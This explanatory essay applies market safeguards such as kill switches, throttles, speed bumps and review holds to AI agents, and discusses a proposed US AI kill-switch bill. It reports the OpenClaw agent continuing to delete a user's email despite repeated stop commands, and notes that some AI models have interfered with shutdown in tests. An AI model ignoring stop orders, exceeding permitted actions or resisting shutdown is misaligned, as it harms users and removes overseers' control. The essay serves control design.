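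A program can stop trading without waiting for a person to decide. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. If the limit had blocked further orders, and the loss had been in the same proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. RTS 6 requires a related automatic stop, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person switches it back on. It also requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of an event. At Knight's pace, five seconds meant 7,400 trades and $850,000 in losses, a small fraction of the actual loss.

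Order throttles lower *r*, and pre-trade limits lower *h*. But the bound is only as reliable as those two numbers. If an agent can start copies of itself, its rate of action can rise while people are deciding how to respond. A single action may also do more harm than anyone allowed for, such as publishing a password that strangers then use. In that case the harm continues after the agent has stopped, as Knight's did while the firm still held the shares.

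### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, couldn't stop an AI agent from deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described the accompanying screenshot.

Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Compaction removed Yue's instruction.

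The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini. According to a later message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she ended all the processes on the machine.

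Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent attempted to delete emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number deleted in the hundreds. Yue's message says the agent was deleting emails but gives no number. One command in the screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, so some may have been recoverable.

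At Knight, people had noticed the problem but took too long to decide. Yue noticed and decided within about two minutes, but could not force the agent to stop from a phone. Her messages were requests to the agent, so they could work only if it read them in time and acted on them. A kill switch has to work even when the agent ignores it. A better place for it would have been the agent's access to the mailbox, because the email provider can refuse further commands whatever the agent does.

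### Stopping an agent and its copies

An operator has several ways to stop an agent, and each leaves something running.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the program | That copy of the agent | Helper agents on other machines |
| Cut off the AI model | Any new decisions | Scripts the agent has already started |
| Revoke credentials | Use of the accounts they open, from any machine | Sessions that remain valid until they expire |
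| Cut network access | Outside actions from that machine | Changes to local files, and jobs handed to other services |

Ending the program is the most obvious step, but many servers automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly. Cutting off the model may not be enough either. A comment in Yue's screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a script that loops on its own can keep deleting without further decisions from the model.

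Revoking an agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that let it into other systems) has the widest reach. It works at the service the agent is using, so the operator doesn't have to find every copy of the agent. Each agent should have its own credentials, for the same reason that a trading firm must know which algorithm sent each order. If an agent shares a key with the payroll system, people will hesitate to revoke the key because doing so also stops the payroll.

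Revocation can be slow, though. Some services accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If tokens last an hour, an agent that takes one action a second can take up to 3,600 more actions after the operator presses the switch. That hour is part of *t*₃ in the formula.

When an agent uses helpers, the order in which an operator shuts them down matters. If the operator stops five helpers while the main agent is still running, the main agent may treat them as failures and start five more. The operator should first block new launches and then stop the existing agents. Making every helper's access depend on the main agent's also helps, because revoking the main agent's permission then revokes the helpers' too.

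Another design gives every agent permission to act for only 60 seconds at a time and has a separate service renew it. To stop the agents, the operator stops the renewals. This stops even copies that nobody has listed, provided every service they use checks the permission, and it limits *t*₃ to about a minute. However, a breakdown in the renewal service also stops every healthy agent.

A trading program has no tendency to avoid being stopped, but some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. An AI agent should therefore not have permission to change its kill switch, the renewal service or the list of running agents, and stopping it shouldn't require its cooperation.

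Operators also have to test the switch under load. RTS 6 requires trading firms to check each year that their controls, including the kill function, can withstand increased order flows, by testing them at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. ESMA's briefing says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including changes to the kill switch's logic. A similar test for an email agent would use a full-sized inbox and try to stop the agent in the middle of a long deletion. Yue's small inbox never triggered the compaction that caused the trouble.

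### Work left half done

Stopping an agent at an arbitrary moment can do harm. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might be stopped when it has switched the website to the new database but copied only half the records, leaving half the customers unable to log in. An agent paying suppliers might be stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, so whoever takes over pays again.

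This problem is simpler in markets. A cancelled order leaves nothing behind, and a firm left with unwanted shares can usually sell them. But if an agent is stopped partway through a database migration, someone has to find out what it had done before they can finish or reverse the work, and the agent's own summary may be incomplete or wrong.

Much of the work of making an agent safe to stop therefore has to happen before any emergency. Database software can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so a stop in the middle leaves the old data intact. That doesn't work across companies, because an airline and a hotel won't hold a joint transaction open for an AI agent booking a trip. For tasks like that, the agent can record each step and how to reverse it before taking the step. If the agent stops after booking the flight, a person or another program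 can read the record and cancel the booking. The record should be kept where the agent can add entries but not change existing ones.

Some steps, such as sending an email or wiping a disk, cannot be undone. These are safest at the end of a task, and delayed where possible. For example, an agent that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days, and has no permission to empty it, can be stopped at any point without losing a file.

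An operator could also give the agent a short time to finish its current step. At ten actions a second, a 30-second grace period allows 300 more actions, which is acceptable if the agent is slow or no longer needed, but not if it is deleting the wrong records. So operators should have an orderly stop command for ordinary use and an immediate one for emergencies, and staff should know beforehand which faults require which command. When they can't tell, the choice depends on whether an unfinished step would do more damage than another 300 actions.

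### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident it called "unprecedented". The provisions below are from the sponsors' print of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

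The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an online service or similar channel, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

The department would also have to write rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to stop running its model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, it would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

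The power to order a stop would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
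- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico wrote of models that the government considers too dangerous. The bill's text is narrower in that an incident must already have happened, but broader in that three of the four types of qualifying incidents require no deaths or damage. Read literally, the loss-of-control definition could cover Yue's inbox if the agent's model were large enough, because the agent was pursuing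 a deletion its user had forbidden. The Secretary would have to respond proportionately, which leaves much to the Secretary's judgment.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

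The print sets a general maximum fine of $2 million for each day of a violation, and a maximum of $20 million a day for violating the part of the bill on emergency orders. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

The government's order would be slow as measured by the formula. Officials would have to learn of the incident, consult two other departments or offices and make a formal determination, which could take days even if everyone agreed. A stop by the company itself could be much faster, but the print sets no maximum time for it, whereas RTS 6 requires immediate cancellation. The department could set a limit in its rules.

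A shutdown would also cut off every customer of the model at once, not just one misbehaving agent. Some of those customers may be using it for work that is dangerous to interrupt, and an order aimed at one company could affect its customers like a market-wide halt. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The company can stop only the copies it controls. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies on other people's computers will keep running.

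The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, with the status "Introduced in House". It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

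## Order throttles

An order throttle caps how many messages a trader may send to an exchange in a given time, which lowers the rate *r* in the bound on harm before the stop. It runs all day, unlike a kill switch, which does nothing until someone decides to use it.

Exchanges mainly use throttles to stop one firm's runaway program from overloading computers that everyone shares. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, known as RTS 7, requires EU trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. A venue's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years. The venue must publish what it does when a member exceeds the limit, but it may keep the limit itself secret.

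### The token bucket

The simplest throttle counts the messages a firm sends in each clock second. HKEX's *Orion Central Gateway (OCG)*, a guide to connecting to the Hong Kong exchange, gives the example of a firm that may send 8 messages per second and sends 12. The exchange accepts the first 8 and rejects the other 4. Because the count restarts every second, the firm could send 8 messages at the end of one second and 8 more at the start of the next, or 16 almost at once.

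A token bucket limits how many messages a firm can send in a burst. Euronext's *Optiq OEG Throttling Mechanism* (2019) describes the version used on Euronext's share markets. A firm with a limit of 100 messages per second has an imaginary bucket that holds up to 100 tokens, and each message uses one. A new token arrives every hundredth of a second until the bucket is full. Further tokens are lost, so a firm can't save up tokens over a quiet hour and use them all at once.

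With a bucket of *B* tokens and a refill rate of *r* per second, the number of messages *N* that can pass in *T* seconds satisfies

*N* ≤ *B* + *r* × *T*

If the bucket is full, a burst of 80 orders passes without delay. A program that sends 150 orders a second uses 50 more tokens a second than arrive, so it empties a full bucket in two seconds. After that, only 100 orders a second get through.

### Refuse, queue or charge

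When a firm sends more messages than its limit allows, an exchange can reject the excess, queue it or charge for it. Euronext lets each firm choose between rejection and queuing when the firm logs in. If a firm with a limit of 100 has chosen queuing and sends 650 messages at once, the exchange processes 100 immediately, queues 500 and rejects 50. The queue takes five seconds to clear. If a firm exceeds its limit many times over, Euronext disconnects it and blocks it from reconnecting for three seconds.

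Queueing suits some users better than others. A contributor to *PUBLIC COMMENT PERIOD*, an online discussion of a proposed throttling standard, pointed out that a trading program would much rather have an immediate rejection than an order that arrives late. Someone who clicks a button on a broker's website probably doesn't mind a short delay but would find a rejection a nuisance. A queue can also lose orders. If the connection drops, Euronext discards the queued orders without confirming or rejecting them, and the firm has to work out which orders went through.

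A throttle treats two firms that each send 50 orders a second the same way, even if nearly all of one firm's orders trade and the other firm cancels nearly all of its orders. Charges usually depend on more than speed. An order-to-trade ratio distinguishes the two firms by comparing the number of orders with the number of trades. A message fee is simpler, since the firm pays for each message whether or not it leads to a trade.

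The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), known as RTS 9, defines the ratio as

(total orders ÷ total trades) − 1

Venues calculate the ratio of orders to trades for each member and each security at least once per trading session, first by number and then by volume. In the count by number, a new order and a cancellation each count as one. Changing an order counts as two, because it combines a cancellation and a new order, and changing a quote that offers both to buy and to sell counts as four. A market maker that changes such a quote 1,000 times and makes 40 trades would have a ratio of about 99.

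RTS 9 lets each venue set its own maximum number of orders per trade. ESMA (2021) found limits that ranged from 50 to 5,000 for ordinary members and from 10,000 to 5 million for market makers. Most venues reported few or no breaches in 2019. Some of the firms and venues that ESMA consulted took this as a sign that members test their programs well, but a limit of 5 million orders per trade is also very hard to break. ESMA dropped its proposal for a common maximum for each type of security after most respondents objected that liquidity differs too much between venues.

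Some exchanges combine a message count with a volume ratio. FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold* reports that CME Group extended such a rule to all its futures and options in 2021. Under the rule, a firm may have to pay $10,000 if it sends more than 10 million messages in a day with a volume ratio above 500:1 in one product group.

### The fees in Italy and Norway

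In 2012 the Italian and Norwegian stock exchanges both began charging for high order-to-trade ratios, with different results.

The Italian fee started on 2 April and applied to firms with a daily order-to-trade ratio above 100:1. They paid one cent for each order over that level, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000:1, up to €1,000 a day. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from other eurozone countries over the two months before the fee and the two months after. Subtracting the change in the foreign shares from the change in the Italian ones removes the effect of events that moved both groups.

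The quantity waiting at the best prices fell by about 20%, and the quantity at the best five price levels by about 30%. Prices moved about 45% further in response to trades. The spread didn't change significantly, so a small investor might not have noticed a difference, but large orders became more expensive to carry out. Friederich and Payne found that liquidity also fell across all venues combined, even though rival venues had no such fee.

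These effects are surprisingly large for such a small fee. Only seven of perhaps 90 firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade beforehand, and afterwards almost nobody paid. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms were trying not to provoke the regulator, which had reportedly asked for the fee. If so, the study measures the effect of regulatory pressure as much as the effect of the fee. The size of the damage is also disputed. An earlier draft of Capelle-Blancard's *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (2017), which studied the Italian market from 2011 to 2013, found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility.

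The Oslo exchange's fee started on 1 September, at 0.05 kroner per message above 70 per trade, measured over a month. Unlike Milan, Oslo didn't count orders that stayed in the book for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compared shares that had high message-to-trade ratios before the fee with shares that had low ones. It also compared trading in Oslo with trading on its main rival for each share.

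Firms with very high ratios cut them. The average across all shares fell slightly, from 17.3 in the first five months of the year to 16.7 in the autumn, but for shares in the largest quarter of companies it fell from 27.8 to 20.3. Spreads, volatility and the quantity on offer were largely unaffected.

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the exemptions. When a share's price rises, a market maker raises both its bid and its ask. The higher bid is an improvement for other traders, so only the change to the ask can count towards the ratio. In Italy both changes counted. Canada's experience fits this explanation. After the regulator there began to base its surveillance fee on messages as well as trades, market makers pulled back and spreads widened by 9%, according to a study that Jørgensen and colleagues cite. But the countries also differed in how much pressure regulators applied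 and in how firms expected the fee to work, so three cases can't prove that the exemptions made the difference.

### India's threshold for registration

India's securities regulator, SEBI, uses the order rate to decide who has to follow extra rules under its framework, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). Small investors who write their own trading programs must register them if they send more than a set number of orders per second, according to a summary by TaxGuru. Even below that rate, brokers must make sure that every order from an algorithm carries a unique identifier. SEBI moved the start from August to October 2025 after brokers and software vendors asked for more time.

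The broker Zerodha, in *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*, says the rules are based on the assumption that most small investors automate trades for convenience, not to run complex, high-speed strategies. The order rate is an easy way to tell the two groups apart because the broker can measure it without reading anyone's code.

An AI platform could use a similar threshold to decide which agents need registration or closer supervision. It would also need a second threshold based on what an agent has permission to do, because speed is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. An agent that makes one bank transfer an hour would be under any plausible speed threshold, even if each transfer were for $10 million.

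### Twenty payments a minute

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, making 20 payments a minute of $500 each. A fault sends every payment to the wrong account, and the company takes 16 minutes to notice and stop it. The loss is 20 × $500 × 16 = $160,000. With a throttle of 2 payments a minute, the loss is $16,000. If the throttle is a token bucket that also allows a burst of 10 payments, the loss can reach $21,000.

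The throttle reduces the loss tenfold only if people notice the fault just as quickly at the lower rate, and they may not. Suppose the 16 minutes consist of 10 minutes until an alarm goes off and 6 minutes to stop the agent, and the alarm goes off after 200 failed payments. At 2 payments a minute, those failures take 100 minutes. The company then loses $100,000 before the alarm and another $6,000 before the agent is stopped, so the throttle prevents only about a third of the original loss. An operator who slows an agent down should also lower the threshold of any alarm that counts failures.

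Slowing the agent also helps a reviewer keep up. If the agent sends 20 payments a minute, a person who can judge 2 a minute can check at most a tenth of them as they arrive. If that person tries to check them all, the backlog grows by 18 a minute, and after one hour it would take another nine hours to clear. If the agent is limited to 2 payments a minute, the same person can in principle check each one before it goes out.

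If only one payment in 100 is wrong, the reviewer sees a wrong payment about every 50 minutes at either speed. In that time, an agent making 20 payments a minute, with a random tenth checked, makes about ten wrong payments, while an agent making 2 a minute makes one, which the reviewer can block. This assumes the reviewer stays alert through 960 decisions in an eight-hour day, which is unlikely given how people respond to repeated approval prompts. A lower rate, or a rule that sends only unusual payments to the reviewer, would be more realistic.

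Exchange throttles are far too loose for human review. A limit of 100 messages a second allows 6,000 a minute, or 3,000 times the two a minute this reviewer could judge. Companies that copy the mechanism for AI agents would have to base the limit on how fast people can respond and how much money the company can afford to lose in that time. In this example the throttle may cause little disruption, since a company with 600 suppliers to pay would still finish in five hours.

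### What to count, and for whom

A simple cap on the number of tool calls counts reading a web page the same as deleting a database. An operator could instead make different calls use different numbers of tokens, just as RTS 9 counts a changed quote as four orders. If reading a page uses 1 token and making a payment uses 50, an agent with 100 tokens a minute can do plenty of research but make only two payments. The operator still needs a separate cap on dollars per hour, because limiting the number of payments doesn't limit their size. Neither cap would stop a single disastrous action that costs no money, such as publishing a password.

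The number of new sub-agents needs its own cap because sub-agents can start more sub-agents. If every agent, including new ones, may start one sub-agent every ten minutes, one agent becomes 64 within an hour. If each may make 2 payments a minute, together they can make 128. Capping the whole group at six new sub-agents an hour would allow at most seven agents after the first hour, and a shared payment limit would hold the group to 2 payments a minute however many agents it had.

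People can also escape a throttle by opening more accounts. Ten accounts limited to 2 payments a minute each can still make 20 in total. CME Group's surcharge rules deal with a similar problem by setting one threshold for each connection and another for the whole firm. For a payment agent, payments are probably best counted at the bank account the money leaves, since they all pass through it whichever agent sends the instruction. This doesn't work for activities with no such control point. Someone who runs agents under several names on several platforms can post ten times as many messages, and no single platform will see the total.

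The operator also has to decide whether to refuse, queue or charge for the excess. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying again at once, which can lead to an endless loop of retries. Queuing lets a person inspect payments before they go out. But if the agent mistakes a delay for a failure and sends the payment again, the supplier gets paid twice, so each payment needs a unique number so that the system can discard duplicates. Charging is the weakest option for safety because it doesn't limit the harm, and an agent that ignores the cost will carry on.

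A version of the order-to-trade ratio for agents could help operators find those that are stuck. An agent that makes 500 searches for every booking it completes is probably stuck. But penalizing a high ratio might lead agents to skip useful checks, much as Italian market makers seem to have offered less when it became costly to update their orders. Following the example of Oslo's exemptions, operators could leave the steps they want to encourage out of the ratio, such as confirming a price before paying.

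### Cancelling in an emergency

A throttle can delay the messages that would limit the damage from a faulty program. On Euronext every order message uses a token, including cancellations. If the program has used up the tokens, the exchange may refuse the firm's cancellations. If a firm with a limit of 100 messages per second has chosen to have its excess messages queued and 400 are already waiting, a new cancellation takes about four seconds to get through, and the orders it is meant to cancel can trade in the meantime. Once 500 are waiting, the queue is full and the exchange rejects any new cancellation.

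CME Group limits cancellations separately, so a firm that has used up its allowance for new orders can still withdraw old ones. According to CME Group's *Messaging Controls*, the exchange starts rejecting new orders and changes at a threshold of 500, but cancellations only at 1,000, both measured over a three-second window. A firm can also cancel many orders with one message. If a firm exceeds the limit for bulk quotes, CME Group rejects its new quotes and tries to cancel all its waiting ones, which the firm can no longer update.

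RTS 9 makes a similar allowance in its ratio, which normally counts cancellations as orders but excludes those that follow the use of a kill switch or a lost connection. A firm therefore doesn't worsen its ratio by stopping in an emergency. None of these rules allows unlimited ordinary cancellations. Sarao's spoofing depended on cancelling orders, and a flood of cancellations burdens an exchange's computers as much as a flood of orders.

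An AI agent should likewise have a separate allowance for withdrawing its own unfinished actions, such as payments that haven't left the bank or queued emails. In the example above, the slower agent made 32 wrong payments. Recalling them at 20 a minute would take less than two minutes, but at 2 a minute it would take another 16, and some of the money might be gone by then.

Repairs need more caution than cancellations. An agent that restores old files may overwrite newer ones, and Knight's attempted repair in 2012 spread the fault to seven more servers. The operator could keep repairs under a low limit and let a person raise it for a single incident. The kill switch should bypass the throttle, because a stop command that waits for a token may arrive too late.

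CME Group also lets firms practise reaching the limit. In its test system, the threshold for rejecting orders is 20 instead of 500, so a firm can easily find out how its program behaves when the exchange starts refusing messages. An operator could test an agent the same way, with a cap of a few calls a minute, and see whether it waits, gives up or looks for another way to reach the tool.

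## Speed bumps

A speed bump delays a trader's messages but lets them all through, whereas an order throttle limits how many the trader can send. The best-known speed bump, at the US stock exchange IEX, adds a delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). It is meant to stop the fastest traders from profiting from out-of-date prices.

### A race to an old price

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $50.00 on one exchange when the price on another jumps to $50.05. The market maker wants to withdraw the offer, but a faster trader can buy at $50.00 first and resell at the new price. This is called latency arbitrage. Both traders saw the same public news, so the faster one profits only from speed. Market makers respond to such losses by quoting worse prices or offering fewer shares, which raises trading costs for other investors.

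According to the federal appeals court opinion *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), every order sent to IEX has to travel through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, but price data from other exchanges bypasses the coil.

Suppose news of a price change reaches IEX and a fast trader's computer at the same moment. The trader's order is ready 5 microseconds later, but IEX needs 50 microseconds to update the prices of its waiting orders. Without the coil, the order would arrive 45 microseconds before the update. The coil delays its arrival until 355 microseconds after the news, when IEX has already updated the prices.

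This works only for orders that IEX itself reprices, such as pegged orders, which follow the best prices across all exchanges. The coil alone does not protect an order at a fixed price, as the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) notes. The owner's instruction to change such an order must also go through the coil.

In 2020 the SEC let IEX add an order type called D-Limit. IEX uses a published formula to check quotes on other exchanges for signs that a price is about to move. When it finds them, a signal turns on for up to two milliseconds, and IEX moves the D-Limit orders at risk to a less generous price. In September 2019 the signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007% of trading hours, yet 33.7% of the orders seeking an immediate trade arrived while it was on. That is about 4,800 times the average rate, which is hard to explain unless some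 traders were targeting those moments.

A 350-microsecond speed bump doesn't give a person time to intervene. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a light, nearly 600 times as long as the delay. The speed bump wouldn't slow a runaway program either. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second would keep sending them at the same rate, and each would arrive slightly later. During its 2012 trading failure, Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second, or roughly $60 every 350 microseconds.

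### Delaying only some orders

IEX's speed bump is symmetric, meaning it delays all traders' orders equally. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that try to trade immediately but lets traders change or cancel their waiting orders without delay.

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump in 2015, with a random delay of one to three milliseconds and an exemption for orders that added enough liquidity. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues concluded in *The Value of a Millisecond* that it had harmed liquidity across the market, because traders on Alpha could see trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes before the delayed orders arrived. But economists at the Bank of Canada found no effect on market-wide trading costs.

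In the US, Cboe proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds for its EDGA exchange. Markets Media's *Everything Slow Is New Again* quotes a Cboe executive as saying this was the difference in time between sending a message by microwave and by standard fibre. The delay would have cancelled out the advantage of firms that pay for microwave links. The SEC's own Office of the Investor Advocate objected that the plan favoured certain participants, according to Zwirb's *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump*. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020.

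The asymmetry that troubled the SEC may also make such a delay effective. In a laboratory market, *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) found that an asymmetric bump reduced participants' investment in speed by 20%, and a longer one reduced it further. A symmetric bump made no difference, which makes sense because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who arrives first. IEX avoids this problem by exempting its own repricing from the delay. Even with the asymmetric bump, most of the spending remained because fast traders were still racing one another.

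### Auctions that make being first worthless

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim traced the race to exchanges handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if ten firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, one of them will be first and take the profit. The economists propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price.

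In the example above, suppose the market maker fails to withdraw the $50.00 offer before the auction. Several fast traders want those shares, but arriving first doesn't help them, so they have to outbid one another. This pushes the price close to $50.05, and the market maker loses very little.

Speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction closes. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than a market maker benefits only if the news arrives when the firm still has time to react and the market maker doesn't. If auctions are held every 100,000 microseconds, that window lasts 10 microseconds per auction, so the lead matters for about one piece of news in 10,000.

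Even in those rare cases, fast firms would compete with one another on price. Investors would wait an average of a twentieth of a second longer to trade, which few people would notice.

### What the races cost

Ordinary market data doesn't show these races because it omits failed attempts to trade. If a firm tries to buy at an old price and its order arrives too late, the order book doesn't change. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that included the failed attempts, covering the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015.

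"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports an average of 537 races per day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a competitor's, but the exchange's computers processed it first. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

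An average race was worth only about £2, but total race profits equalled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside the races, compared with a total trading cost of just over 3 basis points. On a £10,000 trade, an investor would pay a little over £3, including 53p for the cost of races. Dividing the race profits by the total trading cost gives the study's estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. Extrapolated to the world's stock markets, race profits come to about $5 billion a year.

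The race counts are direct measurements, but the 17% is a prediction that depends on market makers passing the whole saving on to investors. The $5 billion figure depends on other markets resembling London. Budish also helped design the batch auctions that these estimates support. Still, the data makes it hard to dismiss latency arbitrage as a myth, as a trading industry lobbyist did in 2016.

### Objections and the rules up to 2026

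One objection is that delays slow the spread of prices between markets. The effect is small for IEX because its coil adds a delay only somewhat longer than the 185 to 341 microseconds that information already takes to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey.

A more serious complaint is that a displayed price may disappear before an investor can reach it. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that 15% of the orders related to small investors it sent to IEX in May 2020 arrived while the signal was on. When it split a large order among several exchanges, the first trades could trigger the signal and move the price on IEX. Citadel could avoid this by sending IEX's share of the order slightly earlier, but it argued that this would add complexity and risk. An anonymous commenter replied that small investors' orders come in at random times and that Citadel chooses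 when to trade on IEX.

Citadel also argues that IEX's new options exchange discriminates "in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", as its lawyer put it at a hearing in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026). On that exchange, market makers can choose to have IEX cancel or reprice their quotes when a price change is imminent. The SEC answered that many market makers can't afford the fastest systems and that ordinary investors don't time their orders to the microsecond. IEX estimated that the protection would be active for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, and up to 0.2% for some options.

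The court ruled against Citadel in May 2026. It had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence, which is easier to show than that the delay improves the market. Much of that evidence came from market makers who wanted the protection, and Citadel, the main opponent, handles about 30% of US trading in share options. In October, OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, said it would handle trades from the new exchange.

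The rules for delays in share trading may soon change. The SEC's Rule 611 bars trading venues from executing trades at a worse price than another exchange's protected quote. A quote is protected only if traders can access it immediately. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) interpreted "immediately" to allow very short deliberate delays, and SEC staff guidance set the limit at under a millisecond. Cboe's four-millisecond delay would have exceeded that limit, so Cboe planned to give up protection for quotes on its EDGA exchange.

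On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, arguing that it had contributed to the race for speed by spreading trading over many exchanges. The proposal would also remove the definition on which the 2016 interpretation rests. An exchange with a longer delay would then have no protected status to lose, but brokers could avoid that exchange more easily. They would still have to seek the best available terms for customers, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that the change could come in early 2027.

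### A delay long enough for review

All these market delays affect which machine wins. A delay meant for review must give a person, or a slower checking program, enough time to examine the action and stop it. That may take a program seconds and a person hours or days.

The formula for harm before the stop shows what such a delay can achieve. Suppose the system holds each action for a time *D* before carrying it out, and that the stop also cancels everything still on hold. If *T* is the total time from the first wrong action until the stop takes effect, the bound becomes

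*H* ≤ *r* × *h* × max(0, *T* − *D*)

In the throttle example, a company lost $160,000 because its agent sent wrong payments for 16 minutes. With a 10-minute hold, only the payments from the first six minutes would have gone out, and the company would have lost $60,000. With a 30-minute hold, it would have lost nothing. A throttle would have slowed the agent all day, whereas the 30-minute hold delays each correct payment by half an hour but doesn't reduce the rate at which payments go out.

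A hold for review helps only under two conditions. First, cancellations must take effect without delay, so the hold has to be asymmetric, the feature that was so contentious at EDGA. Second, someone must be able to notice the fault while the payments are on hold. If the company learns of the problem only when unpaid suppliers complain, the hold delays the complaints too, and *T* grows by as much as *D*.

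UK banks can impose a delay of this kind. They normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 the law has let them hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. The bank must use the time to investigate, for example by contacting the customer or the police, so the safeguard doesn't depend on someone happening to notice the fraud during the delay. The effect on fraud is hard to isolate because new rules that same month required banks to reimburse most victims of such scams, which gave banks another reason to stop suspicious payments.

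Blockchain programs that manage pooled money often use a time lock, which makes an approved change wait before it takes effect. Compound, a lending service, has a two-day lock. Anyone can read the new code during that time, and users who distrust it can withdraw their money. But in September 2021 an update that had passed through the lock contained an error that made the program pay out far too many tokens. The error was public within hours, but a correction had to go through about seven days of voting and waiting. Tokens worth tens of millions of dollars went to users who weren't entitled to them.

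The waiting period can also come at the wrong stage. At Beanstalk, another blockchain project, a proposal had to be public for a day before an emergency vote could pass it. In April 2022 an attacker published a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited a day, then borrowed enough voting power to approve it and carry it out at once. The project lost about $180 million. A delay between the vote and the transfer would have given people time to cancel the transfer, if the project had also given someone the power to do so.

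### Agents competing for the same thing

Batching is useful when AI agents compete for something scarce, such as concert tickets, medical appointments or computing time. If a clinic gives each cancelled appointment to the first agent that asks, agents will check for openings as often as they can. With 500 agents each checking ten times a second, the clinic receives 5,000 requests a second. If the clinic instead collects requests for one minute and then chooses among them, each agent needs to ask only once, and the clinic receives 500 requests a minute.

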